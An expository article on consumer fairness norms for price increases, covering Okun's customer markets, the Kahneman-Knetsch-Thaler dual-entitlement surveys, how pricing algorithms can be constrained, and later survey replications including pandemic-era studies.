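# Consumer fairness norms about price increases as unwritten limits on pricing

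## Limits on pricing that no law states

A fairness norm for prices is a shared expectation about how sellers should set them, which buyers enforce through disapproval and no law requires sellers to follow. Roughly, the norm for price increases is that sellers may charge more when their costs rise, but not merely because buyers want the product more. For *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) surveyed households in Toronto and Vancouver by telephone. Most respondents said it was unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels the morning after a snowstorm. By "fair" the researchers meant only that a substantial majority of the people they studied thought so, and they did not claim that the majority was morally right.

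No legislature enacted the norm, so nobody can look up its wording, and people who agree on the general rule still quarrel over cases. Suppose a shop raises its price after its competitors have raised theirs. One customer sets the new price against what the shop charged last week, another against what the neighboring shops charge now, and the two reach different verdicts on the same increase. (Respondents, Kahneman and colleagues report, objected less to an increase without a cost behind it when competitors had gone first.)

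Buyers rather than courts punish a seller who breaks these norms, mostly by shopping elsewhere. In the same surveys, 68 percent of respondents said they would switch to a drugstore five minutes further away if the nearer one raised its prices while a competitor had to close temporarily. Some of them surely would not bother, since saying so over the telephone takes no effort. But the extra trip is short, and a retailer can regret a price increase after losing far fewer than two thirds of its customers.

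Many US states have price-gouging laws that limit price increases during declared emergencies (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Some forbid "unconscionable" or "excessive" prices, and others set a percentage cap (Congressional Research Service, 2022). The fairness norm applies even when no emergency has been declared.

### Customer markets

In the simplest textbook model, a shortage pushes up the price until enough buyers drop out to end it. Soybeans, cotton and company shares trade in roughly this way, on exchanges where no single seller decides the price. Most sellers instead set a price and wait to see how much they sell, so, as Okun (1975) observed, they know the price in advance but not the quantity.

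The economist Arthur Okun used the term "customer markets" for markets in which sellers set their own prices and buyers know it. These sellers have some market power, meaning that they can raise a price without losing every customer at once, if only because looking for another supplier takes time and trouble. They also often depend on repeat customers.

Okun was puzzled by how much money these sellers seem to forgo. Kahneman and colleagues quote his examples from *Prices and quantities* (Okun, 1981): sports and entertainment firms sell tickets at standard prices to events that clearly have too few seats to meet demand; popular new car models have waiting lists of several months; and manufacturers in a boom let orders pile up and ration shipments, when a higher price would shorten the queue. The trouble of printing new price lists cannot explain this, since Okun reckoned that it might delay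 a price change for days or weeks, but not for years.

Okun's own explanation begins with an innkeeper in a large city full of similar small hotels. Tonight's guests chose the inn because its offer looked good enough. If they can count on the same offer next time, they can return without the effort of finding out what the other hotels charge and what their rooms are like. He pictured that knowledge as written on a card that the guest has to buy. A contented guest has little reason to buy the card, and the innkeeper wants to keep it that way. A higher price, even on a night when the whole city is full, leads some guests to buy the card, and a few of them will find a hotel they like better.

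Suppose the inn has 40 rooms at $100 a night, and on one crowded night it could charge every guest $110 and still fill up. The increase brings in an extra $400. If it drives away one guest who used to stay four nights a year, and the room stands empty on those nights, the inn loses $400 every year. A seller who will never see the buyers again has no repeat business to lose, though Okun thought that reputation could partly stand in for repeat visits, since satisfied buyers talk to future ones.

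The price elasticity of demand is the degree to which sales respond to price. Okun argued that for an established seller it is fairly low in the short run, because regular customers do not start shopping around at once, and much higher in the long run, as information spreads. A firm that cares about its long-run profit will therefore charge less today than the price that would maximize today's profit. A seller who looks only at this month's sales will underestimate the risk of a price increase. Kahneman and colleagues quote a similar argument from the resort industry, "If you gouge them at Christmas, they won't be back in March," as one explanation of why most resort and ski hotels still have more would-be guests than rooms in peak weeks.

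Most regular customers would pay slightly more rather than shop elsewhere, and most suppliers would, if they had to, accept slightly less rather than lose a regular customer. Buyer and seller have to divide that margin, and an open fight over it could wreck the relationship that produces it. So the seller offers what Okun called an implicit contract, a promise to treat the customer fairly that stays unwritten because spelling out every contingency would cost too much. *The Invisible Handshake and the Inflationary Process* (Okun 1980) developed the idea mainly for employers and workers (the "handshake" of the title) and then extended it to firms and their customers.

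In practice, the promise is usually a price that covers cost plus a customary markup. Firms constantly tell customers that higher costs forced them to raise prices, but Okun remarked that no firm can tell them that stronger demand now lets it take a bigger share of the benefit. Loyal customers also gain from the arrangement. When the steel market was weak, imported steel might sell for 10 percent or more below identical domestic steel, but in a strong market, domestic firms' regular customers could count on supplies in proportion to their past purchases, at less than the import price.

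Okun admitted in 1975 that his sketch lacked empirical support. Five years later he had some evidence from the recession of the mid-1970s. Between May 1974 and March 1975, the prices of industrial raw materials, which mostly trade on organized exchanges, fell by 15 percent on average, while producers' prices for finished consumer goods other than food and fuel rose by 10 percent. Both groups of sellers faced weak demand and had much the same information. The difference fits the claim that prices in customer markets follow costs and respond little to demand. It does not establish why, and fear of resentful customers is only one possible reason.

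A case from 1920 provides more direct evidence of motive. During a severe gasoline shortage on the US West Coast, Standard Oil of California, the region's dominant supplier, rationed fuel and held its price, although no government controlled prices or threatened to. The economists Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, whose study Kahneman and colleagues cite, read the company's confidential documents and concluded that its officers worried about their public image and wanted to appear fair. Prices were higher in the East, which had no shortage, but oil companies there paid more for crude and so had an excuse to charge more. The case covers only one company in one summer, but the company behaved much as Okun's innkeeper would.

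### Dynamic, surge and personalized pricing

Okun's sellers seldom changed their prices and did it by hand, but software can now change prices as often as a seller likes. Pnina Feldman, who studies pricing at the University of Virginia's business school, told Foster in *Dynamic Pricing Is Everywhere. Here's How It Really Works* that almost no technical barrier remains, even for grocery stores. She thought the social barrier was much harder to overcome, and pointed to the backlash when the hamburger chain Wendy's raised the idea of dynamic pricing in 2024. Coca-Cola had met similar anger over a vending machine a quarter of a century earlier.

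Three terms need keeping apart. Dynamic pricing means changing a price, up or down, as supply and demand change; the air fare that has jumped since the traveler last looked, a few days ago, is the familiar case. Surge pricing is dynamic pricing that raises the price when demand is high, as when a ride home costs far more just after a concert lets out. (A Saturday ticket that always costs more than a Tuesday one is neither, because the seller fixed both prices in advance and buyers know them before they shop.)

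Personalized pricing means setting a price for a person or group from data about them, and it can happen even when supply and demand have not changed. According to the law firm Willkie (2026), one scenario that worries US regulators is a food delivery company charging a customer more because its data suggest that the customer cannot easily leave home. Shoppers in most markets do not expect this and assume that a shelf price is the same for everyone in the store at that moment, according to the *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), a draft on which the agency has asked for public comment. The agency accepts in the same draft that ride prices may differ between neighborhoods when supply and demand do, and that insurance and credit have to depend on who is buying.

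The FTC was describing whether people expect a price to move, not whether they approve of it. In its draft, the FTC also concedes that Congress has given it no power to ban personalized pricing outright. Some states have gone further, partly turning an unwritten norm into law. New Jersey enacted a ban on personalized algorithmic pricing by grocery retailers and delivery platforms in July 2026, and a Maryland ban for food retailers was due to take effect on October 1, according to Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement On Personalized Pricing*. New York has since November 2025 required companies to tell buyers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, according to Mondaq's *Amidst Uncertainty From FTC, States Zero In On Dynamic And Algorithmic Pricing*. These laws cover differences in price between buyers, so a seller can still charge everybody more on a hot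 day.

### What a pricing algorithm does

A pricing algorithm is software that chooses prices to maximize a stated objective, usually revenue or profit. For event tickets, Foster reports from Feldman, the main inputs are the number of seats left and how sales so far compare with the forecast. Sellers increasingly add the prices on resale sites, and some systems also use the opponent, the day of the week, competing events and the weather. From such data the software estimates how many units would sell at each price it might set. Write *p* for the price, *x* for everything known about current conditions, and *D(p, x)* for the estimated number of sales. The software then looks for the price that makes

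*p × D(p, x)*

as large as possible, if the objective is revenue, or *(p − c) × D(p, x)* if it is profit and each unit costs *c* to supply. What comes out is a price, or, at an airline, a decision about which of several fares to open and which to close. As new sales come in, the estimate changes and the software runs the calculation again.

Suppose the innkeeper with 40 rooms uses such a program on a festival weekend. It estimates that all 40 rooms would sell at the usual $100 a night, bringing in $4,000; 36 would sell at $130, bringing in $4,680; and 27 would sell at $160, bringing in $4,320. It sets the price at $130. The calculation leaves out the revenue lost when a guest doesn't come back in March because of the price, unless someone has included it.

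An innkeeper can restrain the program in two standard ways. One is a hard limit, a condition that the price must meet however much profit that loses. If the innkeeper forbids any price above $100, the program sets $100 and the inn forgoes $680 in profit that night. The program would still set $100 if the loss were ten times as large.

A penalty term subtracts an amount from the objective when a price breaks a norm, but a large enough gain can outweigh it. If the penalty takes $1,000 off the expected revenue of any price above $100, the $130 rate scores $3,680, which is less than the usual price scores. On a weekend when all 40 rooms would sell at $160, that rate scores $5,400, which is more than the usual price scores.

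Neither device is useful until somebody decides which prices break the norm. The penalty also needs a size, which should be related to how much a breach harms the seller. The three questions to answer are therefore what the norm forbids, how much breaking it harms the seller, and how a machine could follow it.

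## The dual-entitlement rule and the surveys behind it

Most detailed knowledge of what the norm forbids goes back to Kahneman and colleagues, who asked residents of Toronto and Vancouver about short invented cases between May 1984 and July 1985. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) cited this work when it awarded its economics prize to Richard Thaler, one of the three researchers.

### How the surveys worked

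Interviewers telephoned randomly selected residents in the evening, half of them women and half men, and spoke with each for about ten minutes. They read out a case, or vignette, such as the one in which the hardware store raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20. Respondents then rated the store's action as completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. Of the 107 people who heard the snow shovel case, 82 percent rated the increase unfair or very unfair. Most other cases had between 100 and 200 respondents.

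The published figures usually merge the four answers into two, which hides how strongly people felt, but a full breakdown exists for a few cases. In one, a small photocopying shop cut its only employee's wage from $9 an hour to $7 after other shops had found reliable workers at the lower rate. Forty-nine percent of respondents called this very unfair and another 34 percent called it somewhat unfair.

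No interview contained more than five questions about fairness, and nobody heard two contrasting versions of the same case. In a companion paper, *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) explain why they kept the versions apart by comparing two prizes, a week in Paris and a week in Paris plus one dollar. Anyone who sees both will choose the one with the extra dollar, but if two groups each rated one prize, their scores would be indistinguishable. Asking one person about two versions of a price increase would exaggerate small differences in the same way. Comparing separate groups is also closer to what a real seller faces, because a customer in a shop sees only one price tag.

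The rules the researchers drew from the survey answers describe only people's opinions. Many of the questions were about wages and rents, and the answers to those followed much the same pattern as the answers about prices.

### The rule as a test

Kahneman and colleagues called their main finding the principle of dual entitlement. Buyers are entitled to the terms they are used to, and the seller is entitled to its usual profit. When costs rise, the two entitlements conflict, and most respondents let the seller pass the whole increase on to buyers rather than absorb part of it.

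Under the principle, people judge a new price against a reference transaction, which is an earlier or usual sale. For a returning customer, the reference price is normally the price they last paid, unless the seller said at the time that it was temporary. For a new customer, it is the going price among competitors. The reference transaction also includes a positive reference profit for the seller. Whether a price change is fair depends on how much the buyer loses and the seller gains compared with that transaction, and on what prompted the change. A seller may raise a price to protect a profit that higher costs threaten, and may leave a price alone when costs fall. A seller may not raise a price because a shortage or a competitor's closure has left buyers with fewer alternatives.

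The researchers stated all this in words. An inequality that does not appear in their papers captures most of it. Write *p₀* and *c₀* for the price and the seller's cost in the reference transaction, and *p₁* and *c₁* for the new price and cost. The buyer loses *p₁ − p₀*, and the seller gains *(p₁ − c₁) − (p₀ − c₀)*. A price increase passes only if

*p₁ − c₁ ≤ p₀ − c₀*

so that the seller earns no more on the sale than before. The condition applies only to increases. A seller who keeps the price where it was, or lowers it, passes whatever has happened to costs.

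A snowstorm does not change what the hardware store paid for its shovels, so raising the price from $15 to $20 gives the store an extra $5 at the customer's expense. Under the dual-entitlement rule, that increase is unfair. If the wholesale price had also risen by $5, the store would have gained nothing from the increase, and the $20 price would have been fair.

In another case, a transportation mix-up causes a local shortage of lettuce. A grocer has to pay 30 cents more per head than usual and raises the retail price by 30 cents. The dual-entitlement rule allows this increase because the grocer gains nothing from it, and 79 percent of 101 respondents accepted it. Lettuce is short in this case too, so respondents evidently objected to sellers gaining from a shortage rather than to every price increase during one.

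Respondents also did not expect sellers to be charitable. In one scenario, a landlord whose costs had risen substantially raised the rent to cover them when the lease came up for renewal. The tenant lived on a fixed income and would have to move out, although other small houses were available. Three quarters of respondents accepted the increase, and more than half of those who did called it completely fair. Self-interest is unlikely to explain these answers, because a random sample of adults contains far more customers, tenants and employees than shopkeepers, landlords and employers.

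### Why the rule is not cost-plus

Cost-plus pricing is a simpler rule that would also fit everything so far. The seller adds a fixed profit to cost, so the price rises and falls with cost. Both rules allow the grocer's 30-cent increase and forbid the hardware store's $5 increase, and they differ only when costs fall.

Kahneman and colleagues therefore described a factory that sells all the tables it can make at $200 each. Its cost per table falls by $20, and it does not change the price. Under cost-plus, the price should drop to $180, but under the inequality it can stay at $200 because the buyer has lost nothing. Of 100 respondents, 53 percent found the unchanged price acceptable. If people were applying cost-plus, about as many should have disapproved of the factory keeping $20 as of the hardware store taking $5, but far fewer did. When the cost fell by $40 and the factory cut its price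 by $20, keeping half the saving, 79 percent approved.

A split of 53 to 47 among 100 people is weak evidence on its own, since sampling error could move it by about ten points either way. The companion paper reports a much larger test. The researchers had started from the hypothesis that cost-plus *was* the public's rule. They collected 975 responses in Toronto to eight versions of a question about a $150 table whose seller now saves $20. The seller was a factory, a carpenter working alone, a wholesaler or a furniture store. Interviewers asked whether fairness required a different price and, if so, what a fair price would be.

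Depending on the version, between 13 and 40 percent of respondents named a price of $130 or less, as cost-plus requires, while between 35 and 63 percent said that the seller need not change the price. The average fair price was between about $140 and $146, which would give buyers between a fifth and a half of the saving. Respondents treated the lone carpenter most generously, and the researchers thought this was probably because his business was small, not because he made the tables himself.

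Kahneman and colleagues also tested whether people think sellers deserve to keep more of a saving when it comes from inventing a better method than when it comes from cheaper materials. They found no sign of this when they compared separate groups, but a faint preference appeared when each respondent considered both kinds of saving in turn. Two thirds named the same price for both. Among the rest, 62 percent named a lower price when the saving came from cheaper materials. People notice the distinction when it is presented to them, but otherwise do not apply it.

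Okun's customary markup, then, describes how sellers justify price increases better than it describes what buyers insist on when costs fall. The rule favors the seller, but nearly half of these respondents consider it unfair for a seller to keep an entire saving. Support for letting sellers keep savings is therefore much weaker than support for the prohibition on price increases that costs don't justify.

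### Which cost counts

The surveys show that people have their own ideas about what counts as a seller's cost. In one question, a grocery store has several months' supply of peanut butter on its shelves and in its storeroom. The owner hears that the wholesale price has gone up and immediately charges more for the jars already in stock. Of 147 respondents, 79 percent called the increase unfair. They apparently counted what the store had paid for each jar, as if the oldest jars always sold first. An economist would say that the jars are now worth more because they will cost more to replace. In the inequality, *c₁* therefore has to be the cost of the jar being sold, not of its replacement.

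To justify a higher price, the cost must also be tied to the specific good being sold. Respondents thought it unfair for a landlord to raise the rent to make up for income lost elsewhere. But 62 percent would let a landlord charge more in one of two otherwise identical buildings because its foundation had cost more to build. Economic theory has little use for this distinction, since the foundation is a sunk cost, already spent whatever rent the landlord charges.

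When people judged wage cuts, they considered whether the business as a whole was making money. In one example, a small company that could easily replace its workers at a lower wage cut their pay by 5 percent. When the company had been making money, 77 percent called the cut unfair, compared with 32 percent when it had been losing money. It is unclear how this applies to prices. Suppose a restaurant loses half its customers. The ingredients for a meal cost the same as before, but each meal now has to cover twice as much of the rent. Under the rule, the restaurant may raise its prices if *c₁* includes a share of the rent, but not if it includes only ingredients. Kahneman and colleagues asked no question about prices that would settle this.

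They suspected that customers confuse the cost of serving one more person with the average cost of serving everybody. A ski hotel that charges $80 for a room in November and $200 at Christmas seems to its guests to earn at least $120 in profit on every Christmas room, since it can evidently afford to rent one for $80. But the November rate may barely cover cleaning and heating, and the hotel may rely on peak winter revenue to pay for the building.

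Another difficulty is that many shops set prices by adding a percentage to cost. At a markup of 50 percent, a $1 increase in an item's cost raises its price by $1.50, and the extra 50 cents violates the inequality. The grocer with the lettuce passed on only the increase in his cost. It is not known whether respondents would also have accepted an increase of 45 cents on the ground that the store always adds half.

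### Discounts and surcharges

In the cases so far, everyone knows what the old price was, but a seller can make that unclear. In one pair of questions, a popular car is in short supply and buyers have to wait two months for delivery. One dealer had been selling at list price and now charges $200 above it, and 71 percent of 130 respondents called this unfair. Another dealer had been selling at $200 below list price and now charges the full list price. Only 42 percent of the 123 people who heard this version called it unfair.

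Either way the customer pays $200 more than last month's customer did, the dealer gains $200, and nobody's costs have changed. The difference between the groups is much too large to be sampling error (chi-squared = 20.91). Kahneman and colleagues explain it by the choice of reference price. A price above list can only look like a loss to the buyer. When a discount ends, some people take the discounted price as their reference and see a loss, while others take the list price and see only the end of a bonus. In the inequality, the second group sets *p₀* equal to the list price, so the price has not gone up. People generally mind a loss more than missing a gain of the same size.

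The same thing happens with pay. Sixty-one percent thought it unfair for a company whose business had stopped growing to cut wages by 10 percent, but only 20 percent objected when it dropped a customary 10 percent bonus. In a recession without inflation, 62 percent called a 7 percent pay cut unfair. With inflation at 12 percent, 22 percent objected to a 5 percent raise, even though it reduced workers' buying power by about as much.

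Later research has found this framing effect, in which describing the same thing differently changes how people judge it, in pricing that follows demand. Heyman and Mellers (2006), in *Perceptions of Fair Pricing*, describe a study of golfers by Sheryl Kimes and Jochen Wirtz. Golfers thought it fair for a course to charge the regular price for the popular early starting times and 20 percent less later in the day, but unfair to charge the regular price later and 20 percent more for the early times.

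In the trade magazine QSR, Sherri Kimes, an emeritus professor at Cornell's hotel school, reports similar results for restaurants. In her study with Ed McLaughlin, respondents rated pricing policies from 1 (very unacceptable) to 5 (very acceptable). "Pay 10 percent less in a slow period" averaged 4.02, and "pay 10 percent more in a busy period" averaged 2.77. A discount for ordering a day ahead averaged 3.77, compared with 2.83 for a premium on same-day orders.

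Discount wording does not always make price differences seem fairer. Kimes and Wirtz also asked diners about several reasons for charging different prices. In another article for QSR magazine, Kimes writes that the wording made prices that varied by time of day, day of the week and table location seem fairer, and that diners' view of charging by table location moved from unfair to fair. But it made no difference to how they saw lunch and dinner prices or two-for-one coupons. Perhaps diners know those practices too well for the wording to affect their judgment. *The Moderating Role of Familiarity in Fairness Perceptions of Revenue Management Pricing* (2007) reports two experiments in which the influence of the wording depended on how familiar people were with the practice, which would fit that explanation.

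Northwest Airlines charged $10 more for a ticket at the airport than for the same ticket online, and a newspaper headline mocked it for charging people who "just" showed up. According to Heyman and Mellers, Northwest's executives pointed out that JetBlue's prices had the same structure. JetBlue disagreed, saying it charged the regular price at the airport and gave a $10 discount to anyone who bought online.

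Pannell Discussions' *The perils of asking people* argues that two contradictory answers can both accurately reflect how people feel, each under its own wording. That seems right, and it means that the discount version doesn't hide people's real opinion and that no survey will reveal a single true verdict on a $200 increase. Sellers still can't make every price acceptable by printing a high list price, since 42 percent objected even when the dealer only ended a discount. And if nearly every customer has always paid the discounted price, few of them are likely to think of the list price as normal.

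### Shortages, captive customers and auctions

Hardship seems to make people judge a price increase more harshly, but most object to some increases even without it. The hardware store may have offended people by profiting from hardship, since a snowstorm is a nuisance and sometimes a danger. In a case without hardship, a community runs short of Red Delicious apples, although every store has plenty of other varieties. One grocer receives a shipment at the regular wholesale cost and charges 25 percent more than usual. Of 102 respondents, 63 percent called this unfair. A majority also objected when a popular restaurant added a $5 surcharge for Saturday night reservations, though hardly anyone needs one. Later surveys reviewed in *Pricing under Fairness Concerns* (2019) also found majorities against demand-driven increases, both with and without hardship.

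People can judge a price unfair even when it has not risen. In one survey question, a grocery chain charges 5 percent more in the one community where it has no competition, although its costs and sales volume there are the same as elsewhere. Seventy-six percent of respondents called this unfair. They must have taken their reference price from the chain's other stores, since nothing in the question suggests that this store had ever been cheaper. The answers did not change significantly when other respondents heard that the difference was 10 or 15 percent.

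That is surprising if people weigh the harm to the buyer, because a 15 percent difference costs a family three times as much as a 5 percent one. But each respondent heard only one figure, and someone who heard all three would surely have called 15 percent the worst. The separate groups seem to have noticed that the chain was using its position, but not considered how much more it charged. The inequality, which either holds or doesn't, fits this result better than a scale of unfairness in dollars would.

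It explains the most unpopular price increase in the surveys less well. A landlord about to renew the lease on a small house learns that the tenant has taken a job very close by and is therefore unlikely to move, so he raises the rent by $40 a month more than he had planned. Ninety-one percent of 157 respondents called this unfair. The increase fails the inequality, but so does the 25 percent increase on the apples, and the inequality doesn't explain why respondents condemned the rent increase so much more. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that people find it exceptionally offensive when a seller deliberately exploits one person's dependence. In today's terms, the landlord was practicing personalized pricing, because he used a fact about his tenant to estimate how large an increase the tenant would tolerate.

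Auctions also let a seller collect the most that any buyer will pay. One survey question described a store that had been out of Cabbage Patch dolls, then a craze, for a month. A week before Christmas, the staff found one in a storeroom, and the managers announced over the loudspeakers that it would go to the highest bidder. Seventy-four percent of respondents called the auction unfair. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the proceeds would go to UNICEF, the figure fell to 21 percent.

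The winning bidder pays just as much when the money goes to charity, and a child whose parents cannot afford to bid still gets no doll. So respondents cannot have objected mainly to the high price or to the advantage of richer parents. Under the inequality, the donation would count as a cost to the store, leaving it no gain from the auction.

But people do have views about how to share out scarce goods. In the companion paper, 191 residents of the Vancouver area ranked three ways of selling tickets to a football game that too many people wanted to see. Sixty-eight percent thought a queue the fairest, 28 percent a lottery and 4 percent an auction, and three quarters put the auction last. Kahneman and colleagues note that ranking the methods by economic efficiency gives the opposite order. An auction delivers the tickets to the people who will pay most for them, while a queue wastes the time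 of everyone in it.

People generally see nothing shameful in selling a house, a painting or company shares for the most that a buyer will pay. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that goods are exempt from the rule if they have an active resale market, and especially if people hold them as a store of value. Someone who pays a high price for a house could resell it for a high price, and so does not seem to have lost anything. This sounds plausible, but they word it cautiously ("appears to be") and report no survey question that tests it. Football tickets now seem to be a problem for the exemption. They are constantly resold online, but the paper lists them with apples and dinner reservations among the goods that a seller may not price at whatever the market will bear.

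### When two reference transactions compete

The rule determines what a seller should do once everyone agrees on the reference transaction, but it provides no way to choose among several possible ones. Kahneman and colleagues expected most disputes to arise from that choice. Customers who assume different reference transactions can each apply the rule correctly and still disagree.

The wage questions show how narrowly people can define an entitlement. In the photocopying case, 83 percent objected when the shop cut its employee's pay to $7 an hour, but only 27 percent objected if that employee left and the owner hired a replacement at $7. Respondents thought the employee who had been earning the old wage was entitled to it, but most did not extend that entitlement to a replacement. An entitlement can also end between the same employer and employees when the work changes. When a house painter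 moved into landscaping, where wages are lower, and cut his assistants' pay from $9 to $7, only 37 percent called it unfair. Judgments about rent were similar. A rent that many people would think unfair for a sitting tenant could be fair for a new one, and few respondents minded if a landlord sold the building to somebody who intended to raise the rents.

A shop that charges everyone the same price cannot treat its regular customers, who remember the old price, differently from newcomers, who know only what other shops charge.

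The kind of seller also matters. In a question that Thaler devised, people imagine lying on a hot beach while a companion offers to fetch a beer from the only nearby place that sells it. The median price people said they would pay at most was $2.65 if the place was a fancy resort hotel and $1.50 if it was a run-down grocery store, even though the beer and the beach were the same. Kahneman and colleagues infer that people would go without a beer they want rather than pay a grocery store what they would willingly pay a hotel.

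Dynamic pricing makes the choice of reference harder still. Suppose a hotel guest paid $90, $110 and $140 on three earlier visits and sees a price of $120 tonight, while the hotel's costs have stayed the same. The price is lower than on the last visit, which gives the guest no grounds for complaint, but it is higher than the average of about $113, and the hotel has no cost increase to justify the difference. Heyman and Mellers argue that in markets like this both the reference price and the reference profit span a range, and that buyers and sellers are less likely to feel entitled to any particular figure.

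Buyers can still feel cheated. Heyman and Mellers asked students at Berkeley about two passengers who start talking on a flight from San Francisco to New York. Mr. Thompson bought his ticket a week ago and paid $400 more than Mr. Stone. Of the students who gave a verdict, 54 percent thought Thompson would find this unfair if Stone had bought his ticket a month ago, and 84 percent thought so if Stone had bought it on the morning of the flight. The $400 difference was the same in both versions, but only the first fitted travelers' belief that those who book early pay less. Where prices move all the time, buyers may partly judge a price against such a pattern, as they judge a hardware store's price against last week's. When there is no pattern, people dislike the movement itself. Kimes and McLaughlin described a Friday night pizza that sometimes costs $16, sometimes $20 and sometimes $24, with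 no reason given, and it scored 2.54 out of 5 for acceptability.

The rule is also silent when the product changes. Neither *p* nor *c* records what the buyer receives, so the inequality cannot tell a price increase on an improved meal from one on the same meal, and it overlooks a package that shrinks at a constant price. (Changes of value and cost during the pandemic led Friedman and Toubia (2022), in *Pricing Fairness in a Pandemic*, back to the same principle.)

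### How much weight the answers can bear

Samples of this size can establish large majorities but not small differences between questions. The sampling error for the snow shovel question is roughly seven points either way, so most people in the two cities clearly disapproved. But the gap between the 79 percent who objected in the peanut butter question and the 74 percent who objected to the doll auction could be due to chance. The striking results come from pairs of questions in which changing one detail shifted the answers by a wide margin, such as 29 points for the car dealers and 53 for the doll.

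All the respondents lived in one of two Canadian cities in the mid-1980s. Kahneman and colleagues thought their broad conclusion probably held for other groups, though the detailed rules might vary. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), which puts the snow-shovel question to language models, speculates that the urban Canadian sample may have leaned left.

A more serious weakness, for anyone who sets prices, is that the interviewers supplied the facts. They told respondents that the grocer had paid exactly 30 cents more for the lettuce, but a real shopper sees a higher price and has to guess the reason. The surveys show how people judge a seller's profit when they know what happened to it. In practice, a shop may satisfy the inequality while its customers believe it has not.

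The questions were also hypothetical, and respondents gave up nothing by calling a price unfair. Someone who says $20 is unfair for a snow shovel may still buy it after a heavy snowfall.

Finally, the answers may partly reflect what people are used to. The researchers asked some respondents what fairness required of a firm and others what they thought the firm would actually do, and the two sets of answers were rather similar. People also expected some decency where nobody could enforce it. They guessed that diners tip about as much on a $10 meal at a restaurant they will never visit again ($1.27) as at one they visit often ($1.28). They thought that slightly fewer than four in ten mechanics would pass up a chance to replace an expensive part needlessly, whether the customer was a regular or a tourist.

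People did not always expect a business to do what they considered fair. In one scenario, a gardener named Mr. Green pays two workers $7 an hour and learns that equally good workers would do the job for $6. When his business was doing well, only 25 percent of respondents said he could fairly replace the two workers or negotiate lower wages with them, but 49 percent of those asked to predict what he would do expected him to try to cut his labor costs.

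## Where the rule holds and how it changes

Other researchers soon asked people outside Canada about cases like those of Kahneman and colleagues, and *Pricing under Fairness Concerns* summarizes several of their surveys. Shiller, Boycko and Korobov (1991) compared 391 people in Russia with 361 in the United States, and Frey and Pommerehne (1993) surveyed 1,750 households in Switzerland and Germany. In both studies, people disliked price increases that widened the seller's markup. The Russian answers are more surprising because the state had set most prices there for decades, so few respondents can have learned the norm from competing shops. Gielissen, Dutilh and Graafland (2008) surveyed 307 people in the Netherlands, who thought it fair to raise a price after costs rose but not after demand rose.

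Maxwell (1995) tested whether people object to the higher price itself or to the hardship that usually comes with it. Of 72 students at a Florida university, 86 percent called a price increase unfair when hardship had driven up demand, and 69 percent did when demand had risen for ordinary reasons. The size of the gap is uncertain with so few students, but a clear majority objected even without hardship.

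### The snow shovel in 2020

For the closest recent repeat of the Canadian survey, *Price Gouging in a Pandemic* (2021), Buccafusco, Hemel and Talley put the snow-shovel question to a large, nationally representative sample of US adults in the late spring of 2020, when Covid-19 was emptying store shelves. Fewer than half called the increase from $15 to $20 unfair, compared with 82 percent in Canada. Answers were similar for a bottle of hand sanitizer that went up by a third, and for potato chips, which are not essential in an epidemic.

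The difference has several possible explanations. Five dollars bought far less in 2020 than in 1985, and a $20 snow shovel may have looked cheap. The order of the questions may have mattered, since the same study found that people tolerated a moderate increase much more readily after they had considered a large one. Americans in 2020 may also have been more relaxed about prices than Canadians had been 35 years earlier. Buccafusco and colleagues lean toward this last explanation and argue that researchers should repeat famous surveys before generalizing from them.

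Other surveys give reason to doubt that the norm had faded. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2022), in *Is the Price Right?*, found that 7,612 Canadian and US respondents generally disapproved of unregulated price increases and had strong moral reactions to them. Snir, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Price Gouging or Market Forces?*, surveyed 904 Americans and 1,043 Israelis in November and December 2020. Sixty-eight percent of the Americans found a higher price for hand sanitizer unacceptable, well above the share in the US survey from spring 2020. The researchers recruited the Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and the Israelis through a business news site and social media, so neither sample is representative of its country.

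The survey by Snir and colleagues is more useful for showing whether the reason for a price increase affects how people judge it. Each respondent judged price increases of about 30 percent on five goods. For each good, a random third of respondents heard that demand had risen, a third heard that lockdowns had caused a supply shortage, and a third heard no reason.

| Reason given for the increase | Unacceptable, United States | Unacceptable, Israel |
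|---|---|---|
| Supply shortage | 46% | 68% |
| Higher demand | 56% | 82% |
| None | 57% | 82% |

In both countries, people judged the price increase more leniently when a supply shortage caused it, as the rule predicts. But the gap was only 11 points in the United States and 15 in Israel, compared with 61 points between the snow shovel and lettuce cases in the Canadian surveys. One reason may be that the Canadian respondents knew how much the grocer's costs had risen, whereas people who hear only of a supply shortage have to guess whether the seller's costs rose at all.

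In the bottom row, people who heard no reason for the increase judged it as harshly as those who heard that demand was behind it. This result should worry sellers most, because they normally post prices without giving a reason.

The kind of product also mattered, at least to the Americans. Across the three versions, 68 percent objected to a higher price for toilet paper and 40 percent to a higher price for Dijon mustard, which the researchers included because the pandemic affected neither its supply nor its demand. Respondents also rated each product's importance to them from 1 to 5. With each extra rating point, Americans were about 3 percentage points more likely to object. Toilet paper scored 4.5 and mustard 2.0, so importance accounts for only 7 or 8 points of the 28-percentage-point gap in objections.

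In Israel, 78 percent objected even to the mustard price increase. Snir and colleagues suggest that Israelis resent any increase, whatever its cause, because they have long felt that their country is too expensive (prices there are on average 20 percent above those in other developed economies). Israelis still distinguished between costs and demand, but most would have objected to an increase on any of the five goods even if the seller had a good cost justification.

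### Who should keep a saving

The Canadian surveys gave weaker support to the other half of the rule, which lets a seller keep the savings when its costs fall. *Pricing under Fairness Concerns* reviews two later studies that further weaken the case for this half.

Kalapurakal, Dickson and Urbany (1991) told 189 US business students about a department store that buys a rug for $100 and sells it for $200, following the usual practice of doubling the cost. A change in exchange rates raises the cost to $120, and the store raises its price to $220. Then the cost drops back to $100. On a scale from −3 (extremely unfair) to +3 (extremely fair), the students rated returning to $200 at +2.3 and staying at $220 at −0.4.

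A score of −0.4 is close to neutral, so the students liked the price cut much more than they disliked its absence. The story also has two possible reference transactions. If the reference is the $220 sale, the rule permits the store to keep its price at $220 after its costs fall. But compared with the original $200 sale, the store now makes an extra $20 on the same rug at the same cost, which the rule forbids.

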